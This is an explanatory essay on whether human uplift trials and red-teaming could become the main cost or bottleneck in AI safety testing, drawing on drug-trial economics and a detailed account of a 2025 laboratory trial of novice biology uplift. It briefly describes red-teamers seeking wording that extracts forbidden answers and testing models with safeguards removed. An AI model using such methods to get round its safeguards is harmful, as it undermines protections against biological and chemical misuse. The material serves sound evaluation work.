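# Could human-subject evaluation become the rate-limiting cost of AI safety testing?

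## What human-subject evaluation is, and what "rate-limiting" means

Human-subject evaluation tests an AI system with people as participants, attackers, raters or comparators. The companies that build large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run many of their safety tests without any people. A typical automated test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that a computer can score quickly and run again on each new model. But some risks depend on what a person manages to do with a model. For example, directly testing whether a chatbot could guide an untrained person through dangerous laboratory work takes volunteers, a laboratory and several weeks. Such studies might come to determine how fast AI safety testing can proceed or how much it costs, as clinical trials did for drugs. Whether that is likely depends on the kind of study and on what "rate-limiting"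 means.

### Uplift studies, red-teaming and human ratings

An uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a comparison between how people perform with the system and how similar people perform without it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran one in 2026 on Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a full protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Six had only the internet, ten had an older Claude model and twelve had the new one. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would have ruined the procedure. The new model's group averaged 4.3 failures per protocol, against 6.6 for the older model's group, and its protocols were significantly better than the internet-only group's.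 Nobody produced a complete protocol. With only six people in the internet-only group, one unusually good or bad biologist could noticeably shift its average.

Researchers do not agree on what "uplift" means. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute to help for people with harmful aims, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, to the change from one model version to the next. Uplift can also be measured as either a ratio or a difference. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose the ratio U = (performance with AI) ÷ (performance without AI), so that U = 1 means no change. When few people succeed without AI, the ratio can be large even if the difference is small. If 1% of novices complete a task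 alone and 5% complete it with a model, U is 5, while the difference is four percentage points. If nobody succeeds alone and somebody succeeds with the model, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning sign in itself.

In human red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a model cause or assist harm, so that the developer learns of weaknesses before others do. Some red-teamers attack a model's safeguards by looking for wording that gets a forbidden answer. Others test how much the model could help an attacker with the safeguards off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the company's tests of the model, reports an exercise of the second kind. Specialists in biology and chemical defence developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model's help saves an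 expert meaningful time. Two of the chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

That spread is hard to interpret because red-teaming usually has no comparison group. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that red-team reports rarely measure what the same people could have done with an ordinary search engine.

In human-rated evaluations, experts grade a model's output or take the same test as the model to provide a baseline for its score. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a baseline from 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience, who answered the same questions about faulty laboratory protocols as the company's models. The median scientist scored 42%, and all the models scored lower. Developers can reuse a baseline like this for later models. Anthropic compared both Mythos Preview and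 Mythos 5.1 with the same 57 people, whom the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics had tested on a sequence-design task.

Graders have to start again with each model's output, and they can rely on judgement alone. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that graders thought it would take 15 working days to reproduce some teams' work without Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model. Both figures are estimates, as nobody timed a team doing the work unaided.

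### Why benchmarks stopped settling the biological question

Until recently, developers could argue that a model that did worse than experts on questions about laboratory biology was unlikely to turn a novice into a competent virologist. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, they lost this argument in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

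Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* calls a poor score a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score "highly ambiguous". High scores are hard to interpret partly because the questions differ from the real work. One common benchmark presents published protocols with errors planted in them, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. Written questions also leave out manual skill, which people acquire mostly by practice.

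Very large gains in scores have not removed the ambiguity. On the Virology Capabilities Test, expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22%, while Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in September 2026. Anthropic still wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether the model crossed the company's threshold of giving people with basic technical training significant help towards a known biological or chemical weapon. The company treated the model as though it did and applied matching safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) similarly treats all three models in that family as highly capable in biological and chemical risk.

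Studies with people have not yet closed the gap either, partly because how much models help novices seems to depend on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a computer-only study, novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. In a physical laboratory in 2025, researchers found that access to models had no significant effect on whether novices completed the core tasks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, later traced part of that result to consequential mistakes by the mid-2025 models, which 2026 models no longer make. Researchers also disagree about how much protection inexperience gives. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that it is a weak defence, since the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory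 skills. Observing novices at work with a current model might resolve that disagreement, but more benchmark questions are unlikely to.

### How a randomised trial works

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign each participant to a group by chance, for example to do laboratory work with or without a chatbot. If volunteers chose for themselves, those who chose the chatbot might be more ambitious or better with computers, and researchers could learn little about the chatbot from their success. With enough participants, random assignment makes the groups similar even in traits that nobody thought to measure, so a difference in results too large for luck to explain suggests that the chatbot caused it.

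Each group is an arm of the trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the report of the 2025 laboratory trial, compares an arm that had LLMs with a control arm that had only the internet. How to interpret the result depends on which tools the control arm may use. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker. A control group with today's tools would probably do better, which would make the same model look less helpful. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a further condition in which the AI works alone. Anthropic included one in its virology trial. Five runs of Mythos Preview without a human participant averaged 4.0 critical failures, and biologists working with the same model averaged 4.3, so the biologists seem to have added little to what the model could do alone, though the samples were small.

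A trial's endpoint is the outcome it is designed to measure. An endpoint can be close to the real concern and still yield little information. In the laboratory trial, the main endpoint was completing a whole sequence of tasks, and so few people in either arm did this that comparing the arms could not reveal much. A written protocol is quicker to collect and grade, but a person can write a good protocol and then fail to carry it out.

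Pre-registration means that researchers record the endpoint and the planned analysis before they see any data. By convention, many researchers accept a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time. If a trial of a useless treatment measures 20 independent endpoints, the probability that at least one of them passes this test is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A team free to pick its endpoint afterwards would therefore be more likely than not to find something to report. Unplanned analyses are still worth doing, but another trial has to test what they find. In the laboratory trial, they suggested that participants with LLMs got further through the protocols.

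Blinding keeps people from knowing who received which treatment. A drug company can give the control arm an identical-looking pill with no active ingredient. Chatbot studies have no equivalent, because participants can see whether they have a chatbot. Those who have one may try harder or trust it too much. Paskov and colleagues, who interviewed 16 people with experience of running uplift studies, list these expectancy effects among the problems that standard trial methods do not adequately handle. Researchers can still hide from graders which arm a participant was in, although a chatbot's prose style may reveal it.

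### The bill, the delay and the shortage

"Rate-limiting" is a term from chemistry. In a chain of reactions, the slowest one determines how fast the product forms, so speeding up the others has almost no effect. People who apply the term to the cost of AI testing could mean that human studies make up the largest part of the testing bill, in which case cheaper studies or a bigger budget would help. They could also mean that the release of a finished model is delayed until the results are in. METR's account gives some support to this second worry, since a rigorous trial can take many weeks and companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

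Or they might mean that too few people can do the work. METR says the main barrier to running more trials, ahead of cost, is a shortage of talent, especially people who can manage a trial's operations. Specialist participants can be scarce too. Anthropic's chemical red-teaming of Mythos Preview relied on two experts, and a larger budget would not quickly add a third with the same background.

An invented release shows how far the bill and the delay can diverge. A developer finishes training a model on day 0. Automated benchmarks take 3 days and use $3 million of computing time. Meanwhile engineers spend 10 days tuning the safeguards, after which a red team attacks them for 14 days at a cost of $200,000. The red team cannot start until the engineers finish, but the benchmarks can run alongside both. Managers then need 2 days to decide. The time to release is the longer of the two parallel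 branches plus the decision:

max(3, 10 + 14) + 2 = 26 days.

Red-teaming is the longest step on the path that sets the release date, so finishing it four days sooner would shorten the release from 26 days to 22. The benchmarks cost fifteen times as much, but the release would still take 26 days if they were instantaneous.

If testing also includes a 56-day, $1.5 million uplift trial, the trial's effect on the release depends on when it starts and whether anyone waits for it to finish.

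| What the developer does | Days from end of training to release | Days saved if the trial were a week shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Starts the trial on day 0 and waits for the result | max(3, 24, 56) + 2 = 58 | 7 |
| Starts 40 days before training ends, on an earlier version of the model, and waits | max(3, 24, 16) + 2 = 26 | 0 |
| Starts on day 0 and releases without waiting | max(3, 24) + 2 = 26 | 0 |

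The trial costs the same in every row but sets the release date only in the first. Even there, shortening it to less than 24 days would not bring the release forward, because the safeguards and the red team also take 24 days. In the last row, the trial does not delay the release, but its result arrives 30 days afterward, so the public uses the model for a month before anyone has finished measuring its risk.

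Vaccaro and colleagues warn that repeating full studies too often could freeze evaluation pipelines, which resembles the first row. Anthropic's practice with Mythos Preview was nearer the second. The company ran its red-teaming and uplift trials on an earlier snapshot of the model because these took longer than the automated tests, then used automated scores to argue that the snapshot was comparable with the final version. This saves time but requires an extra assumption. Anthropic also says that it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. In the example, a shortage of experts would add delay without changing the price. If two developers needed the same red team, one would wait an extra 14 days.

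We use drug development as the comparison because trials on people became a long and expensive part of bringing a medicine to patients. The number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research also halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a trend called Eroom's law. AI researchers have also adopted medicine's main instrument, the randomised trial. But the comparison may fail. A drug remains the same molecule throughout its trial, whereas METR counted four new frontier models launched during the 2025 laboratory trial. Drug companies also generally have to complete trials before selling a new medicine, while an AI developer can choose the third row of the table unless a rule or promise prevents it.

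## Why testing drugs became so expensive

### What Eroom's law measures

Each billion dollars spent on drug research and development (R&D), adjusted for inflation, yielded half as many new drugs every nine years from 1950 to 2010. This trend, called Eroom's law, compares the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves in a year with what drug and biotechnology companies spend on R&D. Sixty years contain about 6.7 halvings, and 2^6.7 is about 100, so a dollar of R&D in 2010 yielded roughly a hundredth as many new drugs as a dollar in 1950. Jack Scannell and his colleagues published the trend in 2012 and named it by spelling "Moore" backwards, since Moore's law describes the exponential improvement of computer chips.

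Nearly all of the change came from higher spending. Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that approvals stayed at about 20 to 30 a year until around 2010, while R&D spending per drug grew. Counting approvals is a crude measure because it gives a drug that barely improves on an old one the same weight as a breakthrough, and an approval in the 1960s the same weight as one today.

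The ratio also doesn't measure the price of a trial, because it includes the money spent on drugs that fail, which are about 90% of those that enter human trials. Suppose a company tests ten drugs at $100 million each. If the FDA approves one, the cost per approved drug is $1 billion. If it approves two, the cost is $500 million, even though the trials cost the same. The equivalent for AI would be the number of reliable answers about risk per dollar of testing. That number could fall because studies cost more or because more of them are inconclusive, as the 2025 laboratory trial was on its main endpoint.

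### Four proposed causes

Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes. In a 2026 interview with Lubroth, *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, he said they still broadly explain the years up to 2010.

One proposed cause of the rising cost is called the "better than the Beatles" problem. New songs would struggle to sell if every Beatles record were free and nobody tired of listening to them. Old drugs compete with new ones in much the same way. Companies discovered and launched nearly all of today's antibiotics before 1970. When a drug's patent expires, competitors can sell generic copies, often at about a tenth of the original price, and the drug works as well as it ever did. Doctors and health systems try the cheap version first, so a new antibiotic has to offer something the old ones don't. Generics made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and make up over 90% now. Companies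 have therefore moved towards diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where drug research has a much worse record.

Testing a new drug against an effective existing drug instead of a placebo can also make a trial much larger. Suppose that 50% of patients recover on a new drug and 20% recover on a placebo. A trial needs about 36 patients per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the comparison is with an old drug on which 45% recover, the trial needs about 1,560 per arm, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference. The cost data fit this pattern. HCPLive reported in *FDA Pivotal Trial Costs Vary By More than $300 Million* that trials were expensive when a new drug's benefits resembled those of established drugs. Uplift studies would face the same problem if their control groups always used the latest chatbots.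 Anthropic's 2023 baseline avoids this.

The "cautious regulator" problem goes back to thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness around 1960 and which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The US Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendment of 1962, which required companies to show that a drug worked before selling it. Later scandals led to further requirements, and regulators rarely removed the old ones. Scannell now thinks the name blames regulators too much, because they probably reflect what society will accept. In the 1950s, researchers could experiment on patients in ways that may have been very productive but would horrify people today.

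Some of the caution comes from the companies themselves. Staff at a trial site typically record a patient's data on paper and later copy it into the company's electronic forms, then someone compares every entry with the original. Adam Kroetsch reports in *How Inefficient are Clinical Trials?* that this checking takes up an average of 25% of a trial's budget. It catches few errors, and the FDA has repeatedly discouraged it. In *Why clinical trials are inefficient*, he explains that companies stick with expensive designs because they prefer methods that have worked before. By the time a drug reaches late-stage trials, a company has already spent heavily on it and may have only one chance to win approval. An AI developer could also stick with expensive tests because they worked before, even if no regulator required them.

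Scannell and his colleagues also blamed a tendency to "throw money at it". Drug research earned unusually high returns from at least the 1960s until about 2000, so adding staff and money seemed a reasonable response to most problems. In the early 1960s the industry's profits were about twice its R&D spending, but R&D spending now exceeds profits. Cancer research is a recent example. In 2018, companies had around 1,500 cancer compounds in human trials, based on cell and animal tests that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate. High US drug prices attracted much of the money. Scannell suspects that failure rates rose because so many candidates were aimed at so few biological targets, but he has not seen a proper analysis.

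The last cause they named is the "basic research–brute force" bias, a tendency to overestimate how much molecular biology and mass screening improve a drug's chances in people. In the 1960s, James Black developed beta-blockers for angina by testing compounds on animal tissue, which Scannell recalls as a piece of beating guinea pig heart, to see how they affected a working organ. By the 1990s, companies had largely switched to choosing a single protein and screening large numbers of molecules for those that bound to it most tightly. This let them test far more compounds, but many of the early ones were potent but otherwise very poor, which became clear only in more realistic tests. Scannell argues that how well a laboratory test predicts results in patients generally matters more than how many compounds it can handle.

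Better existing drugs and stricter rules make individual trials larger or more demanding. Overspending and poor laboratory tests raise the cost per approved drug even if the price of a trial stays the same, because companies pay for more failures.

### The cost per approved drug

Drug companies usually test a new drug in three phases. Phase 1 trials enrol about 50 people on average and look mainly at safety and dosage. Phase 2 trials enrol about 235 and look for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 trials enrol about 630 to confirm it. Those averages come from Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, who used data on thousands of negotiated trial contracts from 2000 to 2018. They estimated the cost of a new drug in three ways, in 2018 dollars:

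| What the estimate includes | Cost per approved drug | Laboratory and animal work | Phases 1 to 3 | FDA review | Studies after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash spent on the approved drug | $172.7 million | 6.8% | 68.0% | 1.5% | 23.7% |
| Also the cost of failed drugs | $515.8 million | 27.0% | 60.5% | 4.6% | 7.9% |
| Also the cost of capital | $879.3 million | 40.2% | 53.0% | 2.9% | 4.0% |

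To include failures, Sertkaya and colleagues divided the cost of each stage by the probability that a drug entering that stage reaches the market. For a drug entering phase 1, the probability is

0.602 × 0.359 × 0.655 × 0.883 ≈ 0.125,

where the four numbers are the chances of getting through phase 1, phase 2, phase 3 and FDA review. Phase 1 costs $7.1 million per drug, which becomes $7.1 million ÷ 0.125, or about $57 million, per approved drug. A drug entering phase 3 has a 58% chance, so the $89.3 million cost of that phase grows only to about $154 million. Laboratory and animal work grows the most, from $11.8 million to about $139 million, because companies do it for every candidate, including those that never reach a human trial.

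The cost of capital is the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. At the 11% a year that Sertkaya and colleagues assumed, a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as about three dollars. This again adds most to the cost of the early stages. The share for laboratory work is less certain than the others because data are sparse and the researchers had to extrapolate from a ratio in an older study.

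Estimates of what a drug costs differ in large part because they include different things. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* (2026), an essay by an early-stage biotechnology investor, cites estimates from $161 million to $4.54 billion. The range is narrower among studies that count the cost of failed drugs. *R&D Costs of New Medicines* (Simoens and Huys, 2021) reviewed such studies and found estimates from $944 million to $2.83 billion.

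Estimates of drug development costs also depend on which companies are studied. An often-cited estimate of about $2.8 billion was based on confidential data on 106 products from ten large companies. Another team used public data on 63 drugs, mostly from small and mid-sized companies, and got a median of $985 million. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* (2023) suggests that the large companies had higher trial costs and that the $2.8 billion estimate assumed lower success rates.

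Averages can also mislead, since a few drugs cost far more than the rest. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) covers 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. It uses the accounts of more than 260 companies to estimate that each additional patient-month (one patient in a trial for one month) costs about $6,500, including the company's other R&D costs. Multiplying this by each drug's patient-months gave a median direct cost of $150 million. With failures and the cost of capital included, the median was $708 million and the mean was $1.31 billion. Leaving out two of the 38 drugs reduced the mean to $950 million.

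Human trials account for more than half of the total cost in every row of the table, and Simoens and Huys found shares of 50% to 58%. Laboratory work is also a substantial share once failed drugs are counted. An uplift study has no direct equivalent of a failed drug, because a well-designed study that finds a model gives novices no help still tells the developer what it wanted to know.

### The price of a single trial

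A single trial costs much less than developing a drug. Pivotal trials, which provide the main evidence for approval, have a median cost of about $19 million, and half cost between $12 million and $33 million, according to *From Signal to Certainty* (2026). AJMC's *more than 100fold cost differences found for pivotal trials* gives costs ranging from $2.1 million, for a trial of four patients with a rare metabolic disorder, to $346.8 million, for a comparison of heart-failure drugs. Trials with up to 100 patients cost $5.9 million on average, and those with more than 1,000 cost $77.2 million. The median cost per patient was $41,117.

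Other sources give higher costs. *Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations* (2024) found published medians from $19 million to $200 million for a single phase 3 trial, excluding the costs of failures and capital. Companies often need at least two successful trials.

Trials can cost far less than $41,000 per participant. *Tolerating bad health research* (2022) puts the cost of trials in a UK publicly funded programme at about £3,300 per participant in 2021 prices, compared with about £35,900 for the pivotal trials behind US approvals. *Registry-Based Pragmatic Trials in Heart Failure* (2017) describes a similar gap between two very large trials. One enrolled more than 14,000 people with diabetes and cost nearly $250 million, or up to $18,000 each. The other, a trial of blood-pressure treatments called ALLHAT, followed 42,000 people over seven years for $120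 million, or less than $3,000 each. These trials had different purposes, and a company seeking approval for an unfamiliar molecule has reason to monitor patients more closely. Still, a tenfold difference suggests that much of the cost depends on how researchers run a trial, not simply on the use of human participants.

It is less clear how quickly the price per patient has risen. George Yancopoulos, who co-founded the drug company Regeneron in 1988, says a trial cost $10,000 per patient when the company started and can now cost up to $500,000. He is comparing an early figure with what sounds like a current maximum, at a company that, according to Kroetsch, mainly develops treatments for rare and serious diseases. Mulcahy and colleagues found that the inflation-adjusted cost of a patient-month changed little between 2014 and 2019. Both accounts could be right if most of the increase came before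 2014, or if patients now spend longer in trials.

There is better evidence that trials have become more complicated. Kroetsch cites research from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, which found that the number of endpoints per trial nearly doubled between 2010 and 2020 and the number of data points collected tripled. Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, calls overloaded designs "Christmas tree protocols". An estimated 18% of trial budgets goes to supplementary or exploratory endpoints, according to the heart-failure review. Long lists of eligibility criteria also slow recruitment.

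### Whether the decline ended in 2010

Writers still often describe Eroom's law as a continuing trend. In *Clinic-in-the-Loop* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to make clinical trials faster and more numerous, writes that the law has held since the 1950s. *The Century of Biology* credits Scannell with showing that the decline has "steadily continued".

Scannell himself disagrees. He told Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion dollars has stopped falling but has "bumped around flat" since 2010. His earlier essay reported a modest uptick, based on the 2020 analysis *Breaking Eroom's Law*. Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020), in *Journal Club*, drew on the same analysis when they said costs had stabilised, so their claim is not independent evidence.

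The flat trend seems much better supported. If output per dollar had kept halving every nine years, it would have fallen by about 70% between 2010 and 2026, and neither Teslo nor The Century of Biology gives figures showing a drop close to that size. The Century of Biology says that approvals have not risen meaningfully and are now around 50 a year, but that is roughly double the level before 2010.

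Even a doubling of output per dollar since 2010 would have reversed only nine years of a sixty-year decline. Part of the recovery comes from a shift towards rare diseases, so the average new drug has fewer eligible patients than before. Many rare diseases have a simple genetic cause, which makes it easier to build good laboratory models and find the patients a drug might help, but common diseases have benefited much less.

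Financial returns stayed high until about 2000, even though output per dollar was falling, because profits from drug sales grew. Returns then declined, and Scannell thinks they were probably below the cost of capital in recent years. They may have risen slightly in the last year or two, mainly because of the new weight-loss drugs.

### Whether trials or discovery drive the cost

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Teslo argues that slow and expensive trials are a bigger obstacle than a shortage of promising drugs. Her main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, and nearly 84% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. A new drug has to prevent more fractures than standard treatment. Fractures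 are infrequent even among high-risk patients, and a better molecule would not make them happen sooner, so researchers typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

People in the industry report something similar. Ben Liu, who runs the drug developer Formation Bio, recalls offering a large company a promising drug candidate and being told it already had more good drugs than it could afford to develop. The Century of Biology, whose author invests mainly in discovery, accepts that the rising cost of clinical development is the main cause of Eroom's law.

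The usual reply is that trials cost so much per approved drug because most of them test drugs that don't work. Scannell's essay supports part of this, since he considers the lack of good laboratory and animal models a major constraint. Bad models send hopeless candidates into expensive trials. On this view, the trial budget is large partly because of earlier mistakes in research, and better drug discovery could lower it without changing how anyone runs a trial.

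Figures from Sertkaya and colleagues allow a rough comparison of the two remedies. Phases 1 to 3 cost about $312 million per approved drug, including failures, so halving the price of every such trial would save about $156 million. If trial prices stayed the same but the chance of getting through phase 2 doubled from 36% to 72%, companies would need half as many candidates up to that point, which would save about $148 million. The savings are almost equal, so the large share of money spent on trials does not by itself show that cheaper trials are the better remedy. Doubling the success rate is ambitious but not absurd, since The Century of Biology reports that drugs whose mechanism has support from human genetics are two to three times as likely to succeed.

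Who pays also affects which remedy looks more urgent. Small biotechnology companies often take a drug through phase 2 and then sell it to a large company, which pays for phase 3. Laboratory work is about 7% of the cash spent on an approved drug, but about 30% of the spending up to the end of phase 2. More efficient discovery can therefore matter a great deal to a small company even if it hardly changes the large company's costs.

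Teslo argues that trials on people often teach researchers how to design better drugs. She is responding to critics who worry that making trials easier would lead companies to test more bad drugs on patients instead of designing better ones. Her example is CAR-T therapy, in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells, engineer them to attack cancer and put them back. The first versions killed cancer cells in the laboratory. Small trials, usually with fewer than ten people, showed that the cells recognised their target in patients but did not last long. Researchers added a second activation signal, and in a study published in 2011 the new cells multiplied more than a thousandfold in patients. In the trial that led to the first FDA approval of a CAR-T therapy, in 2017, 82% of the treated patients went into complete remission.

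## What one uplift trial cost and what it found

The largest laboratory uplift trial so far cost $1.9 million, about a tenth of the median for a pivotal drug trial. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025 to measure how much AI models help beginners with practical biology. About half of the 153 participants could use current models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. After eight weeks, nine people had completed the main sequence of tasks, four with AI and five without.

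### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half were in biological fields. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI models. An independent statistician then assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the internet arm. Participants could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions, or 156 hours in total.

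Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with low-risk materials that did not combine into anything dangerous. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants also did a warm-up task on measuring small volumes of liquid and a later one on measuring RNA. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method, work out what the equipment did and choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

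In the internet arm, software blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Participants in both arms had no access to email or messaging, so nobody could ask an expert for help. The AI arm used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. When these companies released new models in August, the AI arm got those too, so the treatment changed partway through.

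Participants knew which arm they were in, but the people who assessed their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both arms before passing them on. Four people in the internet arm later said they had occasionally used AI for help with the study, but excluding them did not change any conclusions.

### What the novices achieved

The primary endpoint was success at all three core tasks, which 5.2% of participants achieved in the AI arm and 6.6% in the internet arm. Two more successes in the AI arm would have put it ahead. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, the AI arm would get at least four of the nine successes by chance about 76% of the time.

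The researchers had expected many more people to finish. They based the size of the trial on simulations from pilot work, which turned out to be much too optimistic about two of the three tasks:

| Core task | Internet arm, expected | Internet arm, actual | AI arm, expected | AI arm, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
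| Producing a virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

DNA assembly seems to have decided the main result. Participants had to grow cells successfully before attempting the virus, so everyone who produced a virus had completed two of the three core tasks. Fourteen people in the AI arm and nine in the internet arm produced a virus, but only four of the fourteen also assembled the DNA, compared with five of the nine. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies for DNA assembly. The AI arm submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

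AI looked most useful for growing cells. The 14-point gap narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059), and people with AI succeeded about six days earlier on average, counting those who never succeeded as taking the whole trial. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was 17 points and significant (P = 0.025). These results are only suggestive, because the researchers tested five tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI made no difference to any of the tasks, there would still be up to a 23% chance of at least one significant result. The researchers had also chosen in advance to use a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI. A two-sided test would have roughly doubled the P values.

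The AI arm was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps into which the researchers divided the tasks. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Anyone who reached the last step of a task had also passed the earlier ones, so a few capable people could put their arm ahead at every step.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helped at all was about 86%.

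The researchers concluded that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase the number of novices who could complete complex laboratory procedures, but probably gave modest help. Benchmark scores had led many people to expect much more, and the researchers suggest two reasons for the gap. One is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. The other is that participants may have used the models badly. Forty percent of the AI arm never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a cell culture that was growing poorly might have helped a model diagnose the problem.

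Using the models more probably would not have been enough on its own, because the heaviest users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the trial, AI users became less confident that the models were helping them, while people in the internet arm became more confident that AI would have helped.

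### How many people a trial needs

Researchers can estimate how many participants they need before a trial starts. To compare two success rates, the usual approximation is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where n is the number of people in each arm, p₁ is the expected success rate in the control arm and p₂ is the rate with AI. The value of z₁ depends on the significance level, and z₂ on the statistical power, which is the probability of detecting the effect if it exists. For a two-sided test at 5% significance with 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84, so the first term is about 7.85. The square brackets contain the part due to luck, which is largest when success rates are near 50%. The last term is the square of the difference, so small effects need very large trials.

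Suppose that 6% of people succeed without AI, roughly as in the Active Site trial. To detect a rise of 15 percentage points, to 21%, the trial needs

7.85 × (0.0564 + 0.1659) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 77.5 people per arm.

To detect a rise of 5 points, to 11%, it needs

7.85 × (0.0564 + 0.0979) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 480 people per arm.

The Active Site trial had almost exactly the right number of people to detect the larger effect. Its planners chose a stricter power requirement, 90%, but a more lenient significance test, which was one-sided. They expected AI to roughly double the success rate, from 18.8% to 40.4%, so they needed about 75 people per arm, and they recruited enough. But the actual success rate in the control group was 6.6%, and they would have needed about 270 people per arm to detect the same proportional increase from that rate.

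The formula becomes unreliable when only a handful of people succeed, so the researchers replaced the test they had registered with Fisher's exact test, which works for small counts. They made the change before they knew which participants were in which arm.

### What the null result can exclude

A null result means that researchers did not detect an effect. It can rule out large effects, but it does not show that the effect is zero. The difference between the arms was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9.9 to 6.9. Broadly, the data are compatible with a true difference anywhere in that range and hard to reconcile with one outside it.

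The 22-point increase that the planners had assumed is therefore very unlikely. So is the 15-point increase forecast by a group of subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events), who had expected 12% of the internet arm and 27% of the AI arm to finish. Luca Righetti, who worked on the trial and wrote about its lessons for METR, says the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. It also gave researchers a figure for how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement.

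However, the trial cannot rule out a doubling of the success rate. If AI had raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the improvement. If the rate had risen to about 17%, the trial would still have missed the effect roughly a quarter of the time. Whether a doubling matters depends on how many people might try to misuse a model. An increase of six percentage points looks small in a group of 77, but it could double the number of successful attackers in a larger population.

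The trial's design also limits its conclusions. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. They also simplified some tasks and did not require anyone to combine them into a complete project. These choices probably made success easier than it would be in reality. But participants had only eight weeks and could not work on the tasks at home, while a determined attacker might have more time and learn to use the models better. The trial tested only novices using mid-2025 models. A later reanalysis of its transcripts suggests that newer models would avoid some of the mistakes, but only another trial could measure how much that would help.

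Righetti gives 15 percentage points as an example of the larger uplift that a future trial might find. A repeat trial of the same size would have about an 80% chance of detecting an uplift that large.

### What the $1.9 million paid for

The participants spent eight weeks in the laboratory, but four people worked for more than a year to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethics approval and recruit the volunteers. Most of the cost would have been much the same with fewer participants. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models, partly funded the trial. The researchers consulted their funders about the design but did not give them authority over it.

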